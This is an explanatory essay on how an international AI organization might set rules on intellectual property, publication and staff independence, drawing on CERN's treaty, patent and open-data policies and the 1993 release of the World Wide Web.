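# Intellectual property, openness and independence rules for an international AI organization

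## What the organization would do, and what the three kinds of rule mean

An international AI organization is a body that states set up by treaty to work together on advanced artificial intelligence. It might build AI systems, check on the companies that build them, or report to governments on the state of the science. One prominent proposal is modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to do research too large for any one country to do alone.

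The organization's founding treaty, or charter, needs three kinds of rule. Intellectual property (IP) rules settle who owns the technology and who may use it, openness rules settle what the organization publishes, and independence rules settle who may give its staff orders. The right rules depend heavily on the organization's job, and people who use the same slogan often have different jobs in mind. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage used "CERN for AI" for a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies and in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes some advocates who would give the same name to an institute that studies AI safety and builds no AI systems. Brundage also listed the commercial use of the project's IP among the details the slogan leaves open.

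### Three different jobs

A joint laboratory does AI research or builds AI systems itself. CERN does this kind of work in physics. It builds and runs accelerators, and its work has also produced technology, including the World Wide Web. Somebody has to own that technology, and CERN's treaty requires it to make its results generally available. A joint AI laboratory would also face questions about who owns its results and whether to share them, but its product would be far easier to take. A current AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

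An inspectorate checks whether others keep agreed rules, and builds no AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Inspectors invent little, but they see things that the plant's operator wants to keep from competitors, so the agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets that they learn on duty. An AI inspectorate would need a similar confidentiality rule before it needed any rule on patents. Leaks may be a worse problem for AI than for nuclear plants, because Chatham House reports that some researchers worry a thorough evaluation may require the ability to copy the model. A leak could then hurt the company's business and also spread the model before anyone had tested it properly.

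A scientific assessor reviews evidence and reports on it, with no power to inspect or build. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its authors read published climate research and judge what it shows as a whole. Since most of the material is already public, an assessor has little to own or keep secret. Problems arise over the wording of the conclusions, so the most important rules are those on who picks the authors and who can change their text.

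Actual proposals combine these jobs. Chatham House expects that a joint laboratory for AI safety would need privileged access to companies' best models and to their training data, because it would be unlikely to control the most capable systems. Such a laboratory would therefore need both its own ownership rules and an inspectorate's duty of confidence.

Among the international AI bodies that exist in December 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a scientific assessor. It released a preliminary report in July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes from nine countries and the European Union (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). It agrees on methods for testing models,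 which is close to an assessor's work, but it is not an inspectorate. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organization's functions as common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source software. If those are its main functions, it does none of the three jobs.

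### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent is a right to stop others from making or using an invention. A government office grants it for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application, and in exchange the applicant must disclose how the invention works. The right holds even against someone who invents the same thing independently.

Copyright protects the form in which a person has expressed something, such as the text of a program or its manual, but leaves the underlying method free for anyone to use. In most countries it arises without registration. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret*, a commentary on United States law, notes that copyright does not cover a model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) or the methods of training it. Material that AI generates on its own gets no copyright in the United States, because the law recognizes only human authors. This is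 a problem for any laboratory that would let AI write its software. Copyright in a model's weights is also doubtful, because no person chooses the individual numbers.

That leaves trade secrets. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives three tests in its guide to the subject:

- People in the relevant trade do not generally know the information and cannot readily get it.
- The information has commercial value because it is secret.
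- The holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements.

Information that passes all three is protected immediately, without registration or a time limit. This covers a secret combination of individually public parts, which describes many AI training recipes. It also covers failures, because a competitor who learns that a method does not work can avoid the expense of trying it. A list of failed methods has commercial value in AI because a failed training run can use a great deal of computing time.

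Trade secret protection is weaker than a patent in one respect. WIPO's *Trade Secrets* explains that the holder cannot stop a rival who develops the same thing independently or works it out by taking a product apart, and that the rival may even patent it. The protection ends once the information becomes generally known.

AI developers mostly accept that bargain. A patent on a training method would disclose it to every competitor, and the holder would then have to prove that a rival was using the method inside a private data center. Patent offices may also refuse the application. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, a legal commentary on European rules, notes that AI patents can fail because the law excludes the subject matter or because the examiner finds no technical effect. It lists model weights and training protocols among the assets best suited to secrecy. Weights are an especially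 clear case because they are the output of training and contain no principle that an applicant could usefully describe and claim, and all their value lies in having the file. Brundage concludes that because weights are only a list of numbers, keeping them secret and keeping them secure against theft are the same thing. Even if a court punishes the thief, it cannot make the file private again once thousands of people have it.

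Trade secret law fits an international body imperfectly, and a charter would have to fill the gaps. A company that showed its training methods to inspectors who owed it no duty of confidence might fail the third test and lose its protection. International organizations are also usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a company whose secrets leaked from an inspectorate could find no court willing to hear its claim, unless the charter provided a remedy. A joint laboratory that wanted to withhold a model because it is dangerous would need a separate rule, since the second test concerns commercial value and the legal definition does not include danger.

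### Background and generated IP

Joint projects sort intellectual property (IP) by when it arose. Background IP is what a partner owned before the project and brings into it. Generated IP, which CERN also calls foreground IP, is what the project produces. If a company lends a joint laboratory its software for training models, and the laboratory's staff make it run twice as fast, the original software is background IP and the improvement is generated IP.

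The company may worry that lending its software amounts to giving it away, and the other partners may worry that they will own an improvement they can't use without that software. Research contracts usually address both concerns by having each partner keep its background IP and license it to the others as far as they need it for the project.

With AI, this division is hard to apply when the company contributes a trained model and the laboratory trains it further. The further training changes the same numbers that the company supplied, so the resulting file combines the old and new work, and nobody can separate out the company's share to return it.

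### Papers, code, weights and structured access

"Open" can refer to several different acts. Suppose a joint laboratory has trained a model to find flaws in software. This ability is dual-use because defenders can repair the flaws and attackers can exploit them.

The laboratory could publish a paper that explains how it built the model. A skilled team elsewhere could then try to repeat the work, but it would have to write its own programs, gather its own data and pay for its own training run. If the laboratory also released the code, the team would be spared most of the programming. It would still have to gather the data and pay for the computing, and for the largest models the computing is a serious barrier.

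Releasing the weights removes the barrier. Anyone with suitable machines could then download the finished model, run it without supervision and train it further for other purposes. Such a model has open weights. People often call these models "open source" even when the developer has kept the training data and code private, so a charter that promised to support open source without defining it would leave unclear whether that included the data and code.

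The remaining possibility is structured access, in which the weights stay on the laboratory's own computers and outsiders use or study the model under set conditions. An ordinary user might only send in questions and receive answers, while a vetted researcher might examine the model's internal workings on the laboratory's premises. The laboratory can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. Brundage's plan includes a further variant, in which the project would distribute "distilled" versions of its AI around the world without releasing the original. These are smaller models trained on the outputs of a large one.

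These acts differ in how much control remains afterwards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI chips, which are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at will without using up the original. A laboratory can stop lending out computing time, but once it has posted a model's weights, it can take down only its own copy.

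### Independence

Independence means that the staff take instructions only from the organization, not from any government or company. Member states still have a say through a governing council, where they vote together on the budget and the program, and the staff carry out the council's decisions. Under the rule, a minister may not privately tell a fellow national on the staff to drop an inspection or soften a paragraph.

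Governments still have reasons to want influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how every scientific advisory body has to balance governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities against scientists' need for enough freedom from political influence to be believed. Legal form gives some protection. Chatham House argues that CERN is better insulated from political pressure than any national laboratory because it is an intergovernmental organization with its own immunities and direct contributions from governments. The agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization describes it as "independent", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), but the label alone offers less protection, and a reader would need to see the clauses on staff and money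 to know how much it means.

Companies pose a different problem because they seldom need to give orders to have influence. If a safety laboratory can study the best models only with their makers' consent, it has a reason to soften its criticism of them. Chatham House warns that large technology firms could capture such a body through their resources, expertise and leverage. A ban on instructions is therefore easier to write than to make effective, and it protects the organization from governments more than from firms.

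### Why openness and control conflict

Openness lets outsiders check an international body's work. Other scientists can look for errors in a published paper, and with a model's weights they can rerun the tests and try new ones. Openness also spreads the benefits of the work, which matters to a country that has paid its contribution but has no large AI company of its own.

However, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, whatever the laboratory later learns about the model. A laboratory that wrongly withholds the weights can still release them later, which favors waiting when the danger is uncertain.

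It does not favor waiting forever, because delay also does harm. Patients, farmers or programmers go without a tool they could have used, and errors that outsiders would have caught stay in place. Others can still build the same thing independently, so withholding it only delays wider access, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead the laboratory is. There is little reason to withhold a model that only matches what anyone can already download.

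A charter can resolve some of the conflict by treating different kinds of information separately. Brundage wants the weights under the strictest security and the project itself in public view, arguing that excessive secrecy would deprive its security designs of outside criticism and lead other countries to suspect a race. The testing network's members have a similar idea on a smaller scale. The Canadian institute, as AISI summarizes its argument, wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method but to withhold data on chemical, biological or cyber hazards and the details of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. One reason for withholding material is to prevent misuse. Another is that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill.

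Some of the conflict remains. Brundage suggests trying to limit each group inside the project to only some of the methods for building advanced models, so that one leaker or defector could not reveal them all. But Brundage concedes that limiting knowledge too much might make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust.

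## CERN's rules and how they have worked

CERN's member states put its rules on openness and independence into the treaty that created it, but the treaty has no article on intellectual property. CERN's management wrote the intellectual property rules decades later and can change them far more easily than the states can change the treaty. An AI organization that copied only the treaty would lack CERN's rules on intellectual property.

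### What the Convention requires

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the organization to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it. The article also bars CERN from military work and requires that the results of its experimental and theoretical research be "published or otherwise made generally available". According to CERN Courier's *CERN’s ultimate act of openness* (2019), the founders agreed on this text when the public was acutely aware of what nuclear technology had done in the war.

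The duty to publish leaves CERN some discretion. It sets no deadline and does not require CERN to provide anything free of charge. The phrase "otherwise made generally available" allows forms of release other than a journal article. The duty also applies to "results", a word that more clearly describes the measured mass of a particle than a magnet or a computer program.

The CERN Convention has no exception that lets CERN withhold results that could do harm. The security exception in the last paragraph of Article III protects the member states' secrets. Members must help people and scientific information move between them, but no state has to share information if it considers that doing so would be "contrary to the interests of its security". Under Article X, an amendment takes effect only when every member has accepted it in writing. If an AI laboratory with the same charter found a simple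 way to strip the safeguards from widely used models, it would have no clear legal ground for keeping the method secret, and a single member could block an amendment to create one.

Article V gives each member state one vote in the Council, where government delegates set CERN's policy. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, but approving the budget requires two thirds of the states voting, and approving a new program or appointing a Director-General requires two thirds of all member states. Under Article III, admitting a new member requires the consent of all existing members.

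States with equal votes pay very different amounts, because Article VII ties their contributions to national income, averaged over three years. CERN lists 1.23 billion Swiss francs in contributions from its 25 members for 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of that, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia less than 0.2%.

The large payers are also protected in the Finance Committee, where the members' representatives examine the budget before the Council votes on it. Under the committee's rules, set by CERN (2022), a budget recommendation needs the support of two thirds of the states voting and also a majority by contributions. Its supporters must pay at least 70% of the contributions of the states present, with abstentions counting as votes against, and at least 51% of all contributions. The second requirement is a form of weighted voting, since each state's vote counts in proportion to what it pays.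 On the 2026 figures, if every state attends, Germany can block a recommendation together with either Britain or France, while Britain and France fall just short without a third state. The nine smallest payers can also block it by denying it two thirds of the states, although together they pay under 6% of the contributions. If a more expensive project adopts CERN's equal votes, its large payers will probably ask for a majority by contributions as well.

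Under Article VI, the Director-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. The governments keep their influence through the Council, which appoints and can dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, and decides which outside organizations CERN works with.

Under Article IX, CERN has legal personality in its member states, so it can own property and sign contracts there. It has to negotiate any immunity with each state, and receives only the privileges that both sides agree it needs for its work. The agreement with Switzerland dates from 1955 and the one with France from 1965, when the site spread across the border, according to a CERN presentation on governance (2017). The agreements with host states matter most because the hosts' police and courts are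 the most able to reach the laboratory's computers. An AI laboratory would want such terms in force before it stored any valuable weights on a host's territory.

### Who owns what CERN invents

CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) updates rules from 2010. CERN sent it to the Finance Committee for information, without asking for a vote. The policy applies when CERN passes on technology under a written agreement, either for use outside particle physics or for commercial use. "Technology" includes inventions, hardware, software and know-how.

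CERN normally owns what it develops in its own research program and licenses it to others. It transfers ownership only in exceptional cases, when that seems the best way to spread the technology. In a joint project, the partners first list the background IP that the work will need. Each partner should own the results it produces, and partners may jointly own results they produce together. When a company pays CERN to do research, CERN normally owns the results.

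CERN insists on free use of the technology for its own science, whoever the owner is. When a partner owns the results of a research collaboration, CERN takes a free, worldwide license with no end date. The license also covers work that partners and contractors do for CERN's program. With its own use guaranteed, CERN can be flexible about who owns the technology.

When spreading a technology conflicts with earning money from it, CERN puts spreading it first. It also undertakes not to compete with industry, and it normally transfers technology as is, without guarantees or liability. Anyone in the world can read CERN's physics research, but companies in the member states, which fund the laboratory, get mild preference for its technology. CERN tries to give all those companies an equal chance by advertising what is available.

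CERN will consider granting an exclusive license in two cases. The first is when a technology needs a large investment to reach the market and the company or its investors want protection from competitors. The second is when a technology came out of joint or contract research that the industrial partner paid for in full. In both cases, exclusivity depends on the company exploiting the technology, so it cannot use the license to keep an invention off the market.

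### Patents, delay and money

An inventor who describes an invention at a conference can no longer patent it, because patent offices require inventions to be new to the public. CERN therefore expects its staff to report promising technology to its knowledge transfer experts and to keep it out of public view until they have decided how to protect it. Inventors hear within four weeks whether CERN will seek a patent. The rule for staff in CERN's *Policy on the Use of Patents as a Tool for Knowledge Transfer* (2019) is "patent first, publish after". If a paper is about to appear, CERN can file a patent application quickly and finish its assessment later. In contract research, CERN keeps the right to publish the scientific results but may delay publication for a reasonable time so that they can be protected.

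CERN argues that patenting is entirely in line with its mission, because a patent is a form of publication. A patent does let people read about the invention, but its owner can stop them from using it for up to 20 years. In practice CERN patents little. It files only when transferring the technology would otherwise be impossible or very difficult, or when not owning the patent would damage the organization. It files no "defensive" patents, which companies collect mainly to guard their own position.

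CERN also drops patents readily. Twelve months after the first filing, it files an international application only if a company has shown interest or a spin-off already exists. At thirty months it wants a paying licensee, or one close to signing. Once a patent is seven years old, CERN keeps it only if license income exceeds the cost of keeping it, or if the licensees make that likely. Otherwise CERN abandons the patent, and anyone may use the invention. The main reason is cost. In CERN's example, protecting one invention in ten countries costs about 250,000 francs over 20 years. In a presentation at CERN, Elfering (2020) counted 48 patents in 17 families (sets of patents that protect one invention in different countries). CERN's breakdown of its 2018 portfolio includes accelerator and detector patents but none in computing, because CERN advises against software patents.

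Most of the license income goes back into technology transfer. Suppose one technology brings in 600,000 francs in a year after costs, and the department behind it has no other such income. The money is first split equally, with 200,000 each for the team that developed the technology, its department and CERN's knowledge transfer fund. But a team can receive at most 100,000 a year from one technology, so it gets 100,000. The department gets 200,000, which is its ceiling. The remaining 300,000 goes to the fund, as would any income above 600,000, and pays for projects that spread other CERN technology. The team's share goes into its operating budget for the next year, not to its members personally. The whole 600,000 francs is about 0.05% of what the member states pay in 2026, so CERN gives up little by putting dissemination ahead of revenue.

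### Software and the military ban

CERN favors open-source licenses for its software. Its Open Source Programme Office, set up in 2023, has since reported an agreement that software there is open source by default. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) recommends an open-source license for software that others can build on, for projects that depend on outside contributions, and for programs of mainly academic use. It recommends a proprietary license where, for example, a commercial partner wants a specialized program, the developers have good reason to keep control of the code, or non-experts might produce altered versions that harm CERN. This last ground is the closest thing to a safety exception in CERN's policies on technology, but it covers only harm to CERN.

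CERN often has less choice than these criteria imply, because most of its software includes outside components and other institutes often help write the rest. CERN must then check whether the components' licenses are compatible and who else has to agree.

Open-source release also weakens the ban on military use. CERN's IP policy rules out any transfer of technology for military applications, and CERN can make this a condition of an ordinary license. Open-source licenses, however, let people use a program for any purpose, so CERN concedes in the software policy that the non-military clause "cannot be enforced" for such programs. CERN also has no control over who reads its published papers. The two rules in Article II are therefore in tension, because CERN can refuse to do military work but cannot keep armies from using the results it publishes.

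The ban has more effect on CERN's choice of partners. In Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the physicist John Ellis describes accompanying a Director-General on a visit to a research group abroad. The talks went well until the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers, and the meeting ended early. CERN also turned down an institute that had approached it, after checking and finding that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. Ellis names neither institute, and the paper argues for keeping such bans, so these stories are better evidence of what CERN intends than of how often it succeeds. CERN does work with some institutes that also do military research, but only with their civilian groups, and only if a fence across the campus separates those groups from the military ones.

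Ellis accepts that CERN cannot easily monitor every outside scientist. About 12,000 of them, from more than 100 countries, do most of the research there. Still, Ellis credits the ban with making CERN acceptable to countries that are hostile to each other. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, from Iran and the United States, and from Russia and Ukraine until its agreements with Russian institutes lapsed in 2024.

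### The release of the World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web at CERN in 1989 to help scientists around the world share information about their work. By 1992 it had a few dozen servers, and Berners-Lee and his first collaborator, Robert Cailliau, were wondering how to spread it. CERN owned the rights. As Cailliau recalls in *Twenty years of a free and open www*, one option was to charge a royalty for every installation. Another was for the two of them to buy the Web from CERN for a lump sum, leave and found a company. Cailliau was at first inclined to do this.

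The example of Gopher discouraged them. Gopher was a competing system for finding documents on the internet, and its use stagnated after its owner, the University of Minnesota, started to ask for royalties. Cailliau also thought they had little to sell. The Web consisted of some standards and a few unpolished programs, and would have had to compete with well-developed networks. He writes that they cared more about making something useful than about getting rich.

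Cailliau and CERN's lawyers took about six months to make the decision official. The lawyers had never handled such a case, and CERN belonged to some 20 states, which made the work harder. On 30 April 1993 two directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a statement that put three pieces of software into the public domain: a basic browser, a basic server and a library of common code. CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in them, as Dinmore's *30 years of a free and open Web* (2023) recounts. The statement also included a caution, quoted in Scientific American's *Happy 20th birthday to the free open web*, that the release "does not constitute a precedent" for CERN's other software.

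The Convention's openness clause probably helped bring about the release, but it left CERN a choice, and people there in 1993 chose well. CERN Courier describes the release as arguably a consequence of the clause, and Cailliau mentions the spirit of the Convention as an argument for a free release. If the Convention had settled the matter, however, the two men would have had no reason to discuss prices, and CERN would have had no reason to rule out a precedent.

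According to CERN, there were more than 500 known web servers by late 1993, and the Web accounted for 1% of internet traffic. Hoogland attributes the Web's success to the release. Gopher's decline supports this view, although the Web and Gopher also differed in design, and some of the Web's growth came before the release.

Berners-Lee at first considered a GNU license, which lets people use and change a program but requires them to share altered versions on the same terms. iRights.info's *The World Wide Web* reports that CERN worried large computer companies might ignore the Web if it carried any licensing risk. Putting the code in the public domain in 1993 removed that risk, but it also let others appropriate CERN's work without crediting it. In November 1994, CERN released the next version of its server under its own open-source license. CERN explains that it kept the copyright and gave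 everyone a permanent right to use and modify the software for free, as long as they credited CERN. It later came to prefer GNU-type licenses. The 1993 code stayed in the public domain because CERN could set new terms only for new versions.

By then the project was leaving Geneva. Berners-Lee had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the summer of 1994 to create the World Wide Web Consortium, which took over the software, and CERN never released another version. European governments had paid for the invention, but within two years its main home was an American university. CERN Courier suggests that CERN would release the Web again today, even knowing what became of it, but under a modern open-source license.

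### Papers, data and hardware

CERN has since written separate rules for each kind of research output. CERN's *Open Science Policies* require authors to make all their peer-reviewed research articles free to read, normally under a license that allows any reuse with credit. For electronics, CERN issued an Open Hardware Licence in 2011 (Intellectual Property Watch, *CERN Issues Open Hardware Licence For Electronic Designs*, 2011). Ayass's *CERN Open Hardware Licence* compares it to an open-source software license because anyone may see, study, change and share the design documents. According to *The CERN Open Hardware Licence*, CERN also wanted to track where its designs went and to get credit for them.

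The rules on data are more cautious. They apply to the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, whose representatives helped to write the policy that CERN (2020) adopted. The policy has four levels:

- With each published result, the experiments release additional data that help others to reinterpret it.
- For teaching, they prepare small, simplified datasets that are not suitable for new research.
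- Processed collision data, good enough for new research, come out in stages. The aim is to start within five years of the end of a run, which is a period of data-taking. An experiment may hold data back while its own analyses are under way, and it releases the full datasets only when the collaboration closes.
- The raw data never come out in full. Outsiders could not make meaningful use of them, and even the experiments' own members have no general direct access.

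The public data on CERN's Open Data Portal has still grown quickly, from about 30 terabytes when the portal opened in November 2014 to about 5,000 by June 2024, according to Naim (2025).

The delay gives the teams time to understand their data and make the discoveries themselves. There is no commercial or military reason for it. People who spent years building a detector want the first use of what it records, and CERN would struggle to recruit them otherwise. Researchers at an AI laboratory would probably want the same, even without concerns about profit or security.

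### Why openness cost CERN little

CERN's main results have almost no direct commercial value. No company could have sold its 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson or used it to undercut a competitor. CERN's by-products can be worth money, and it handles them much more like an ordinary research institute. It claims ownership, delays publication, files some patents and occasionally licenses a by-product to only one company.

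CERN can treat scientific results and technology differently because a particle measurement and a new kind of detector are separate things. In AI the two often coincide, because a trained model can be both a project's main scientific result and its most valuable product. A laboratory that released the weights as a scientific result would have no product left to license. It would also give up far more than CERN ever risked, since 600,000 francs is tiny compared with what a leading AI model can earn.

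CERN's work also had little military value, partly because its founders limited it to fundamental research on high-energy particles and left reactors and weapons to national programs. It had some value, since laboratories that worked on lasers and missiles wanted to collaborate. CERN could keep them out because its partners did their military work in separate groups, often in fenced-off areas. An AI model cannot be divided into civilian and military parts in this way. If an international AI laboratory published the weights of a dual-use model, its ban on military work would bind only its own staff.

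Even a physicist who has read every paper from the LHC cannot produce the collisions, because that takes an accelerator in a 27-kilometer tunnel. The released data are also hard to use well, and CERN warns outside scientists that they will lack the unwritten knowledge that the experiments have built up over decades. CERN can therefore publish nearly everything and remain the only place where anyone can run these experiments. An AI laboratory keeps similar protection when it publishes a paper, but loses it when it publishes a model's weights.

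Finally, no company has been ahead of CERN in its field. Firms supply it with magnets and electronics, but none runs a larger collider, so CERN has never needed a competitor's secrets for its main work or lost a commercial lead by publishing. A joint AI laboratory would start in a field that companies dominate. If it were behind them, it could publish its own models at little risk, because others would already have better ones. But it might also need the companies' technology and data to catch up, and they would be unlikely to share these with a partner that had a duty to publish. If it were ahead, each release would give away its lead to the companies and to states outside the organization.

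The Web is a counterexample, because CERN gave it away with good results despite its enormous commercial value. But few people could see that value in 1993. The Web was also a shared standard, so each new server made it more useful to everyone else, and a fee that kept people away would have reduced its value for those who paid. An AI laboratory might produce some things like this, such as common methods for testing models or formats that let different systems work together. An advanced model is different, because it works just as well for its owner if nobody else has a copy. The Web is therefore a good precedent for giving away standards and tools, but a much weaker one for giving away the most capable models.

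## The case for a fully open public laboratory

Despite these differences, some scientists and campaigners want states to copy CERN's openness closely. They argue that a few companies control too much of AI, and that a publicly funded laboratory should share its work with everyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy center there. Its most persistent advocate has been Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Aachen who helped found CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories now called CAIRNE. About 600 researchers launched the network's program in June 2018, and CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023) reports that more than 2,100 AI experts backed it within ninety days.

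### What the advocates want published

Marcus has been the least specific. In a 2017 New York Times essay that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small to teach machines to read, and that company laboratories concentrated on narrow problems such as advertising. Marcus envied CERN's physicists, who "share their results with the world", and wanted AI to become a public good. The essay does not mention code, data or weights. Later, in *Where we are right now on open source*, Marcus called it "terrifying" that a single company could decide to release its models without outside oversight. A public laboratory with a review board might satisfy Marcus, but reviewing each release beforehand is hard to combine with publishing by default.

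Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that Hoos would make any public European model open source so that others could adapt it. In *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, Hoos told Scholl that the Aachen research group usually publishes its software as open source so that others can reproduce its results and build on the work.

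His network, CLAIRE, is more guarded. Its 2023 statement calls for AI research and technology that is "available broadly and publicly", which could mean several things. *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*, CLAIRE and euRobotics' plan from the same year, describes a center that would hold sensitive data, and a center could not simply publish patients' records. In *The European Commission is playing with words* (early 2026), Hoos and Morten Irgens, a fellow board member, listed six features that they thought had made CERN succeed. They included its treaty and its public funding but not its duty to publish.

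Advocates of a digital commons, a resource that a community shares and manages under its own rules, focus more on data. Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning* argues for shared rules on data, models and code, and for a legal duty to be transparent about training data. Open Future also wants to balance openness against responsible use and people's digital rights, so it does not call for releasing everything.

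The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that wants governments to build AI as public infrastructure, instead asks for essential AI tools to be "universally available for free or at-cost", as libraries and electricity are. A laboratory could meet that demand through structured access, without releasing the weights. A fully open laboratory therefore combines the most ambitious parts of several proposals, and none of these advocates has asked for all of it.

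### Checking, access, power and talent

A company that calls its model accurate or safe usually expects outsiders to trust its own tests. An open laboratory would publish its code and weights, so outsiders could run their own tests. They could also use its training data to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions, or where a bias came from.

Open Future describes a case in which open data made such a check possible. The nonprofit LAION had released LAION-5B, a very large dataset for training image generators. Researchers at the Knowing Machines project studied how LAION had built it and found that the curators had relied heavily on other AI models to choose the material. The blind spots of those older models could then pass into every new model trained on the dataset, and outsiders could not have traced this if the dataset had been private.

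If a laboratory showed its data and weights only to a few vetted researchers, they would catch many errors, but the laboratory would be choosing its own critics. Full release avoids that problem, although hardly anyone could afford to check a large training run by repeating it.

The case for wider access starts from the fact that few firms or countries can pay to train a leading model. If governments pay once and give the model away, everyone else pays only to run and adapt it. For example, a small maker of industrial robots could train the free model further on data from its own machines. David Bisset of euRobotics, the robotics association behind the moonshot plan, told Science|Business that Europe has many small firms with such specialized data, and that a public facility would have to be accessible to them.

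Poorer countries would gain less than this suggests, because running a large model also takes expensive computers. To help them, the laboratory would have to lend out computing time as well as publish. Sastry and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI" that would only provide computing resources, for any large research project.

Membership also matters, because a country excluded from a European laboratory could still download whatever the laboratory published but would have no say over which languages or diseases it worked on. The EU already shuts non-members out of some projects in fields it considers strategic, such as cybersecurity, and Swissinfo quotes one interviewee who calls the same treatment in AI "the worst-case scenario".

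Access is also meant to weaken the largest companies. The Public AI Network argues that AI tends toward concentration because computing power, data and specialists are so expensive, and because a company with many users can use their feedback to improve its product. It expects AI companies, like social media and app stores before them, to offer good terms until customers depend on them, then raise prices or cut quality. A free public model would limit this, since a company could not charge much more than its advantage over the free model was worth to customers.

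Companies already give away some models, but they can stop. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that companies fund much open-source software through sponsorship and wages, but that this arrangement is breaking down for the largest AI models because they are expensive to train. A laboratory with a treaty budget would be a steadier source of open models. Openness alone is not enough, as Open Future also accepts, because a company with the most computers and customers can profit from a free model more than anyone else.

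CLAIRE's precedent is the sequencing of the human genome. In the 1990s Celera Genomics set out to sequence the genome for profit. Governments, led by the United States, decided that the knowledge was too important to leave to one company, and their public project made the genome available to researchers and industry.

The evidence that openness attracts talented people is weaker. Hoos told Science|Business that probably every one of his doctoral students could earn much more at an American technology company, and took this as a sign that enough people care about more than money. But those students had already chosen a university, so their choice reveals little about people who did not. In the interview with Scholl, Hoos also admitted that industry attracts researchers with its data, computers and number of good colleagues. Chatham House adds that some researchers may avoid a public body that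 lacks the most capable systems. Public-interest work probably attracts some people, but the laboratory would also need to offer them enough computing power.

### The charter of a fully open laboratory

No advocate has drafted a full charter. These five rules would put the view into practice:

1. The laboratory publishes its papers, code, training data and model weights. It may withhold only personal data and material that belongs to others.
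2. Anyone may use, study, change and share what it publishes, for any purpose and without paying.
3. The laboratory does no military work.
4. Only governments fund it.
5. It gives no company or state exclusive rights or early access, and accepts no background IP on terms that would prevent publication.

The duty to publish is stricter than CERN's duty to share its "results", because a laboratory could otherwise publish a paper about each model without releasing the model itself.

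The license rule could build on an existing standard. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU make the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI a minimum condition for funding, and reward projects that go further. That definition requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but not the data themselves, so a fully open laboratory would have to release more.

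The ban on military work comes more from CERN than from the campaign for an AI laboratory. Hoos opposes lethal autonomous weapons, but CLAIRE's 2023 statement cites AI's growing effect on military defense as one reason for Europe to invest. The open license would also leave the same gap in the ban that exists at CERN.

Hoos and Irgens want the laboratory to be funded only with public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. They say CERN works this way, which is a slight exaggeration, because CERN also does research that companies pay for. Tremolada's *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* describes a less strict manifesto from Bologna, whose signatories would allow private partners under transparent rules. One signatory was Yann LeCun, then chief scientist of Meta AI.

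The ban on exclusive deals would also be stricter than CERN's policy. It follows from the Public AI Network's demand that nobody be able to close off a public good and charge for access. The drawback is that the laboratory would have to refuse any software that a company offered only on condition of secrecy, and write its own.

### Help for those already ahead

Anyone can use what an open laboratory publishes, including the companies whose power its founders want to reduce. Celera, for example, combined the Human Genome Project's public data with its own to assemble its version of the genome. The public project still achieved its purpose, because everyone else could use the genome without buying it from Celera.

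Advocates can therefore reply that openness does no harm by helping the leaders if it helps everyone else more. Sharing knowledge plausibly does help others more, because a leading company already knows much of what a public laboratory would publish, while a university in a poorer country might learn a great deal.

The reply is weaker for methods that save computing power. Suppose the laboratory publishes a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model. A company with a hundred times as many chips as a university frees up a hundred times as much computing power, and can use it to train a better model that it keeps to itself.

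A share-alike license, like the GNU licenses that Berners-Lee considered for the Web, would do little to prevent this. Most such licenses require a company to share its changes only when it distributes the altered program, so AI companies can avoid sharing by keeping the program on their own servers and selling access. The gaps in copyright protection for methods and weights would weaken such a license further.

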